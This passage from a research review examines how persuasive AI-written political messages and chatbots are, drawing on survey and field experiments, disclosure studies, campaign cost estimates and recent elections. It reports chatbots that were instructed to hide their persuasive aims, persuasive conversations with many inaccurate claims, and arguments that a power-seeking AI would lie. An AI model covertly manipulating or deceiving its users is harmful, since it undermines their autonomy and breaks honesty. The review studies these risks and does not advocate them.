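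Barnes doubts that short messages could bring this about, because people evolved to resist manipulation by strangers and campaigns have found no cheap and reliable way to change political views in a brief encounter. Barnes sees more danger in AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months, whose influence might resemble that of an opinionated spouse. Barnes gives a 30% chance that each of these becomes possible early enough to matter, but calls the numbers "very made-up", and rates the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems that pursue power against human wishes. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, likewise expect more humanlike systems to gain persuasive power through ongoing relationships with users.

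*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, considers how persuasive current AI systems are across a wide range of abilities, including deception, building relationships and creating new ideologies. Linch's best guess is that they are more persuasive than the average person but less persuasive than the average professional. Experiments suggest they are more persuasive than that, but Linch gives more weight to the apparently limited influence of AI persuasion in the real world. Linch also argues that ethical experiments may understate the danger, because an AI system trying to take power would have no reason to avoid lying.

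None of this follows from the Stanford findings, because in those experiments people chose the goal and wrote the prompt, and each reader saw a single text. The findings matter to this debate mainly as a possible lower limit on how persuasive AI can be, since static messages may persuade less than conversations with AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that directly by having some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the LLM. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about seven points, roughly twice as much as in the Stanford studies. So conversation explains only part of the gap between the Stanford results and the 9.4-point average. Differences in models, issues and participants probably explain much of the rest.

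The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points when they combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training they had tested. About 30% of the factual claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Giving the LLM information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, which makes personalized persuasion look less important than many people feared. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

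Lin and colleagues found smaller effects on views of US presidential candidates, although a third of the effect remained a month later. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted candidate ratings by about ten points on average, according to an article on Brewminate. The difference may be partly because the US candidates were exceptionally well known.

Persuading people through conversation still requires their attention, however. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked for nine minutes on average. Many stayed longer than necessary, since they needed to complete only two turns to be paid. But they had already signed up for a paid survey, and the researchers say it is unclear whether people would hold such demanding political discussions voluntarily.

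### Does disclosure help?

Bai and colleagues list several possible safeguards, including mandatory disclosure of AI-written political content and digital watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI text). The European Union already requires some disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are interacting with AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this kind of disclosure reduces persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

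| Disclosure | Attitude shift in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Learning the chatbot's purpose halved its persuasive effect and made people less accepting of the campaign's methods. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar result for ChatGPT conversations meant to correct misconceptions about economics.

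Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research which found that labeling static messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. So a label might not have weakened the LLM texts in the Stanford study, even though most readers took them for human writing. A label may even make people more receptive. In experiments that Walsh describes, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave everyone the same argument against their own position, and people were more open to it when they believed that AI had written it. They saw AI as better informed than a human and less intent on persuading them.

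Disclosing intent therefore looks more promising than disclosing AI authorship, but people can still be persuaded. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment still moved by more than six points, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Disclosure also depends on campaigns being honest about their purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want it to be binding and open to audits, but someone who sends letters in the names of invented citizens is unlikely to comply.

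## Whether the effect survives outside a survey

Long before LLMs could write political messages, many political scientists held that campaigns and media messages usually change few minds, especially in general elections. This view is known as minimal effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, tested it with 49 field experiments, which compare real voters contacted by a campaign with similar voters it left alone. Mail, calls and visits in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate the evidence allows is one in 175.

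Nine of the experiments were new. In 2015 and 2016, canvassers from a national organization knocked on doors and gave some voters a political message and others an unrelated one. The voters later took online surveys, which they had joined by mail. Questions about which candidates they supported were mixed in with dozens of others, so few people were likely to connect the survey with the visit. The average effect was again zero.

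Kalla and Broockman attribute this to what voters already know. By the last weeks of a general election, most people have heard the arguments they want to remember, and they can use the candidates' party labels to decide how to vote. Replies from the opposing campaign can't explain the result, because that campaign couldn't have known which voters the researchers had assigned to receive a message.

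Survey experiments usually find small persuasive effects. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that messages tend to move people of different parties slightly in the intended direction. This is compatible with zero effect in the field. A survey experiment measures people's views right after they read a message, often on a fine scale, while a field experiment near an election measures whether a voter who may have glanced at a leaflet picks a different candidate days or weeks later.

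Bai and colleagues cite this literature, noting that campaigns' attempts at persuasion typically have small or no effects. They describe the shifts they measured, two to four points, as small but comparable to those in earlier persuasion research. The Stanford result is therefore consistent with minimal effects, since the LLM messages produced the small shifts that human messages usually produce in surveys.

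Minimal effects research doesn't predict that messages about policies will fail. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people can't use party labels to pick a side. A referendum on a smoking ban would resemble the Stanford experiments more closely than a presidential election would. People also hold weaker views on less prominent policies and hear fewer opposing arguments about them, which leaves more room for persuasion. An assault weapons ban is a harder case, since most Americans know where their party stands on guns even without party labels on the ballot.

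Contact long before a general election also seemed to work when researchers measured its effect immediately. The average effect was 3.2 percentage points, excluding one unusual study. But the effect had faded in the two studies that measured it again later.

### From readers to the public

The Stanford participants read their messages in a paid survey. Outside a survey, people have to notice a message and choose to read it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and argue that nearly all research on AI persuasion covers only the second. They cite the Stanford study as an example of research on single messages, and think such research may understate how persuasive an LLM can be in conversation.

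Participants in the treatment groups also read only one side, with no reply from a gun-rights group or a tobacco company. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides reduced, and often eliminated, the effect of emphasizing one consideration over another. Argyle (2025) argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on newer, larger studies, that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A real debate would probably shrink the shifts that Bai and colleagues measured, though less on issues where one side is much better funded or where nobody replies.

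It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because participants gave their second answers in the same survey. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had people either talk to a chatbot or watch a three-minute video in favor of in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points, a little over a third of the effect, remained five weeks later. On an index of three questions, each with a five-point scale, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points, so more than half remained. Estimates of how long persuasion lasts therefore depend partly on the measure. Neither figure applies directly to a 200-word text, which takes a minute to read and may be easier to forget.

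Demand effects, or answers given to please the researchers, would mean that some of the shift was not real. Bai and colleagues reply that demand effects do not usually occur in online survey experiments like theirs. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested this by telling some participants what the researchers expected to find, and the results barely changed. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, but even a small bias matters when the shift is only two points. It could also make LLM and human messages look more similar in persuasiveness by adding the same amount to the measured effect of each.

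Bai and colleagues add that if demand effects were at work, the results would be more likely to carry over to settings where the source's views are just as obvious, such as campaign ads and direct mail. This is less convincing, because someone who adjusts an answer to please a researcher has no similar reason to please the sender of a leaflet, who will never see their answer.

The samples probably cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. Study 3, which had the most representative sample, found a shift similar to those in the other two studies. But people who sign up for paid surveys may be more willing to consider a stranger's argument. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of their chatbot transcripts, people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more engaged than people who had clicked on an ad on Meta, Facebook's parent platform.

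An example with invented numbers shows how quickly these steps reduce an effect. Suppose a message shifts its readers by three points, a campaign gets it in front of 10% of the public, 20% of those people read it, and half of the shift lasts:

3 points × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.03 points on average across the public

In this example, only 2% of the public reads the message. Those readers become 1.5 points more supportive, so average support across the public rises by 0.03 points. That average depends heavily on the assumptions. If the campaign reached 80% of the public and half of them read the message, the average increase would be 0.6 points, twenty times as much, without any improvement in the writing. Making the message twice as persuasive would raise the average increase from 0.03 to only 0.06 points.

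### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The most direct test of AI persuasion in everyday use is a field experiment from November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used the same kind of chatbot without this instruction. The third group did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

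| Condition | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The single conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the conversation would shift answers by about 11 points and the stealth persuasion by about 1. Earlier conversation studies found shifts of about ten points, so Kalla's participants were not unusually hard to persuade. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

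The stealth chatbot could argue for a policy only when the policy came up, and people who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails might go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. The small average effect could mean that many users heard few arguments or none, or that they heard plenty and ignored them. If exposure was the problem, a company that wanted to persuade its users could make the chatbot raise the topic itself, although users might then notice. Raising the topic wouldn't help if the arguments failed even when people heard them.

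Exposure was not the only difference between the two treatments. The open conversation focused on one topic and came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effect of arguments made in the first weeks of the stealth condition.

The experiment supports the general point that a message's effect on people who must pay attention is little guide to its effect on people who needn't, and that applies to static messages too. But the ratio of ten to one doesn't carry over, because a chatbot that waits for its topic depends on what the user wants to talk about, whereas the sender of a letter or an ad chooses the topic and the time. A static message can therefore raise its topic more easily than Kalla's stealth chatbot, though the reader can still throw the letter away. It also can't respond to a reader's doubts, and the evidence on how much that matters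 is mixed. Conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments, but Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that in other research they did no better than a single basic argument. To find out how well LLM-written letters or posts persuade, researchers would have to send them to people who had not agreed to read them and measure opinions in a separate survey, as Kalla and Broockman did with canvassing.

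### What it costs to persuade someone

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of getting people's attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, they found that chatbots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as human videos. They then estimated how much a campaign would have to spend to persuade one person with each, starting in both cases from the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks.

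For the video, they assumed a YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip, costing $50 per thousand views. They also assumed that a real ad would have only 1% of the effect of a video that survey participants had to watch, or 0.05 percentage points. Persuading one person would then take 2,000 views and cost $100.

The researchers ran ads on Meta inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. In a second round they offered people $1, and they also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. They assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive as it was in the survey, so that one conversation in 20 would persuade someone.

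| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on the two assumptions about how much of the survey effect survives. Chen and colleagues took the 1% for ads from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. They chose the lowest because field experiments find such small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. At the median estimate of 14%, the YouTube ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The chatbot would also lose its lead over the $100 ad if it kept less than about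 half of its survey effect with Prolific users, or less than about three quarters with unpaid users from Meta.

"Persuaded voter" also overstates what the experiment measured, which was support for a tuition policy. Chen and colleagues count each new supporter as a vote, which might be roughly right in a referendum on that policy but not in a general election.

The estimate still gives some support to worries about AI persuasion, because it suggests that chatbots could already compete with advertising on price. The models have also improved. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a short campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49.

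A better model doesn't make more people want to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta ad, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing such an ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes, and that recruiting everyone on Prolific in the United States would produce 5,500. A month of YouTube ads might reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, with much less effort from viewers. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but that this could change as more people used them.

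For the Stanford finding, the breakdown of costs matters more than the totals. Each conversation with an unpaid user recruited through Meta cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents went on running the LLM and almost all the rest on getting the person to take part. A campaign that paid to show people a static message by GPT-3.5 instead of one by a lay writer would save on writing but not on distribution. Text that costs almost nothing helps most where distribution is also nearly free, as with posts from fake accounts or emails to legislators. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than chatbots, but they did not estimate the cost.

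### The 2024 and 2026 elections

Many commentators expected generative AI to disrupt the 2024 elections, in which much of the world's population could vote, but Simon and Altay concluded that its influence fell short of those fears. Felix Simon returned to the question in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), after the newer conversation studies had appeared. He accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He discusses research on conversations rather than the Stanford messages, but the attention problem is at least as serious for an unsolicited text.

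Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no sign of effective AI persuasion in politics or on social media. His evidence comes partly from the US midterm elections of November 2026, which Willer had worried about a year earlier. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet they lost heavily, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

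Tadepalli also looks at covert operations. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli thinks experiments are persuasion on "easy-mode", since participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source and may not hold strong views.

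The election results are weaker evidence than they look. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and the economy, the candidates and the president's popularity affect a midterm far more than any kind of advertising. The spending figure also covers ads made with AI, which aren't necessarily more persuasive than other ads. The low response rate to texts may have as much to do with texting as with AI. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns were using AI mainly to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

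Small effects would also be invisible in data like these, because polls that miss by four points can't reveal a shift of half a point. Even an experiment with a simple comparison would need nearly 16 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the average shift of 0.03 points in the invented example, if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against the large-scale persuasion some people feared, but poor evidence against small shifts.

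Covert use is even harder to rule out. OpenAI can only report the operations it finds, and those may be the clumsiest. Tadepalli asks whether an anonymous account posting in an obvious AI style has ever changed anyone's mind, but a successful fake would not have that style, and few readers in the Stanford experiments suspected that an LLM had written what they read. This is a reason for uncertainty rather than evidence that hidden campaigns succeed, and even well-written fake accounts still need an audience.

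Small shifts can also matter when an election is very close. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a campaign contacted a million voters and persuaded one in 800, it would gain 1,250 supporters. Kalla and Broockman regard that rate as practically zero, and their data can't distinguish it from no effect at all. A close election makes such a small effect more important, but no more likely to exist. It also makes everything else a campaign does more important, such as leaflets and phone calls, and the opposing campaign can use an LLM too.

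Perhaps the best reason to expect more influence is that people increasingly go to chatbots of their own accord. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, notes that millions of people in France consult one every day and that the issue could be important in the coming election campaign there. Chen and colleagues warn that as people come to rely on AI for political information and voting advice, someone who gained control of these systems could use that trust for mass persuasion.

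Kalla's experiment is evidence against a strong version of this worry, because a biased chatbot had very little influence over eight weeks of ordinary use. But the experiment covered only one economic policy. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate to support may be undecided and looking for advice. That conversation could be closer to the openly persuasive one in Kalla's study, which moved people by 21 percentage points, than to the stealth condition. People's habit of asking chatbots for advice would not help senders of static messages like those in the Stanford experiments, who would still have to find willing readers.
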